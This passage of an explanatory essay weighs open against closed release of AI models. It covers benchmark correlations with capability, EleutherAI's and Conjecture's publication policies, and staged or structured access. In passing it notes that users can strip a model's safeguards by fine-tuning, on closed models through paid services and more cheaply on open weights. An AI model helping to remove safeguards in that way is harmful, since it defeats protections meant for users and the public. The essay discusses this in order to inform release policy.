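where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 100% if the rankings are identical and around zero if they are unrelated.

MT-Bench, which grades conversations in a way meant to match people's preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these supposed tests of alignment were about as closely related to capability as capability tests were to each other. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher score and call it progress in safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

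We can't tell from these correlations whether safety research made any of the models more capable, and both tests measure how much people like a model's answers, which is a small part of safety. But the correlations are a reason to check capability separately before claiming differential progress. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to show that their methods have little effect on general ability.

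*Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* do well by that standard, since neither paper's method made the models more capable in general. Open science with results like these helps safety without directly giving anyone a stronger model.

### EleutherAI and Conjecture

Connor Leahy and Sid Black helped found both EleutherAI and Conjecture, an AI safety company, but the two organisations adopted very different publication policies.

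In a reply to Hobbhahn and Räuker, a member of EleutherAI accepted that the group's releases might contribute to capability, but only very little, because its models were far behind the frontier. The size of the models supports this. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model, but GPT-3, released nearly two years earlier, was almost nine times as large. Hobbhahn and Räuker agreed that the models helped safety research, but replied that researchers who don't care about safety can benefit from access too.

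Conjecture decided not to publish models by default, though it might make exceptions. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into secret, private and public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capability had to start as secret. A private project could become public only if everyone on it and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders the company consulted agreed.

The policy also restricted what employees could tell one another. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that they all keep it is

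0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

Conjecture therefore wanted as few people as possible to know each secret. It recognised that researchers who share less are more likely to duplicate one another's work and get less help with their ideas.

EleutherAI's and Conjecture's policies are similar in some ways. EleutherAI never promised to publish everything, and both organisations thought that merely knowing that something works can speed up AI. For this reason, EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* blames nearly all the harm from GPT-3 on OpenAI's paper. Conjecture told its staff not to reveal even that the company was using an already published technique to train models faster.

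EleutherAI and Conjecture differed mainly in what they had to reveal. EleutherAI was copying a well-known model, while Conjecture expected its safety research to turn up new ways of making AI more capable. It is consistent to be open about a copy of a known model and secretive about new ways to increase capability. Leahy seems to have seen no contradiction, since he later joined EleutherAI's board when it became a non-profit in 2023, according to *The View from 30,000 Feet*.

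EleutherAI still works openly. Other groups now release large models, so it has shifted more towards studying how models learn and how to make them safe. It develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning and runs a programme on safer pretraining with the research organisation FAR.AI. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

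It is hard to say whether EleutherAI's openness or Conjecture's secrecy worked better. Anyone can read *Deep Ignorance*, a paper EleutherAI contributed to, and try to replicate it, but outsiders wouldn't know if Conjecture had stopped an important training method from spreading.

### Releases are permanent

Conjecture warned in its policy that nobody can take back information once it is public. The same is true of weights. Seger and colleagues write that an open release has no "undo" function, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later learns. They can also remove the model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that users have sometimes done this to closed models through paid fine-tuning services. It is far cheaper to do with public weights.

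Safety research on an open model can do less to protect that model's own users, because they don't have to switch to a safer version. If an outside researcher discovers a serious flaw, the developer may have to retrain the model, because Zingg and colleagues say there is no simple, robust way to patch a language model. People usually want ordinary software updates because they improve the software, but a safety update may remove something users like. The discovery is therefore most useful for future models. The developer of a closed model can at least replace the version that everyone uses.

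Because a developer can't take back a published model, it also has a reason to wait when it is uncertain. It can still publish later, and researchers will get much of the scientific benefit. The case for waiting is strongest for models with abilities that no public model has. Delaying another model like Olmo 3, which is weaker than many models people can already download, would prevent very little harm and would hold up useful research.

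Developers may be able to make releases less risky without withholding the whole model. AE Studio (2026), an AI company, worked with Anthropic on a way to store dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model and remove those parts before release. In the company's tests, simulated attackers couldn't train the knowledge back in. If this works for large models, researchers could still study nearly everything else about them, but removing the dangerous knowledge wouldn't stop a competitor from learning how to build a better model.

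### Options between open and closed

A developer that doesn't want to publish everything immediately has several other options. Each preserves a different part of the scientific benefit.

| Option | What researchers keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Experiments on the newest models | Freedom to choose any question, and the ability of anyone to repeat the work |
| Delayed release | Full independence once the model is public | Early study of the newest models |
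| Publishing only safety methods | The findings about safety | Some of the details and materials needed to check or extend them |

Structured access means giving chosen researchers controlled access to a model without publishing its weights. Seger and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A company can offer a research interface that allows more fine-tuning and inspection than its ordinary service, or let approved researchers download the model, which risks leaks. With an interface, the company also supplies the computing power. Many academics lack that, so an interface could be more useful to them than the weights of Kimi K3.

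This would let safety researchers test their findings on frontier models while revealing very little to competitors about how to train one. It therefore looks good for differential progress, but it depends on companies cooperating. A company may favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Seger and colleagues also warn of "independence by permissions", where researchers do honest work but can study only the questions the company permits. They suggest that a body representing several interests could decide who gets access.

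Researchers are also looking for ways to check a company's claims without unrestricted access to its models. More than 100 people discussed secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and similar methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). These methods could help outsiders confirm how a company trained or tested a model, but they would be much less useful for trying new ways of training it.

Delaying release probably reduces the benefit to capability research more than the benefit to safety research. A leading company gains little from a training method that its competitors replaced months ago, whereas researchers can study many safety questions just as well on an older model. If Moonshot had waited another six months to release Kimi K3, the model would have been about 11 months behind the frontier when researchers received it, instead of five. The extra delay would matter little for a study of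 data filtering but could matter a lot for a study of new behaviour in AI agents.

A developer can also use the delay to learn about the model. In a staged release, it first offers smaller versions through an interface and watches how people use them. If it has to keep adding safeguards, that is a sign that publishing the weights would go badly, since users could remove those safeguards.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that permanently keeping open models behind the frontier leaves everyone dependent on a few companies. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the most capable models for hidden flaws, even if businesses and governments relied on them. Structured access could allow that inspection, but it wouldn't end the dependence on a few companies.

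Bostrom considered a policy of being open early and closing later, when AI becomes dangerous. This would keep most of the early scientific benefit. But openness is appealing partly because competitors who expect to share in the results have less reason to race, and a developer that can close at any time can't credibly promise to share. Developers could also find it hard to close once people expect every model to be open. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore want developers to say in advance what would make them stop releasing weights.

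**Publishing safety methods but not capability methods** is the most direct way to aim for differential progress. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. But it is difficult to decide what counts as safety. A better way of selecting training data, for example, could make a model safer, more capable or both. Nielsen makes a similar point about missile shields, which are defensive but might make a country more willing to attack first. He thinks people need to keep reassessing such judgements and get independent opinions.

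Withholding everything useful for capability would also prevent some safety research. *Deep Ignorance* needed a complete training recipe to produce a safety result. Zingg and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to release weights, data and training methods, and mention publishing everything except the data as one option. That would protect private or copyrighted text, but outsiders couldn't repeat the original training with some of the text removed.

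Developers could publish complete recipes for small models well behind the frontier and only safety findings for the newest ones. This would let researchers keep running experiments like *Deep Ignorance* without giving competitors the latest training methods. Researchers would still need structured access to the most capable models to find out whether their results hold there.
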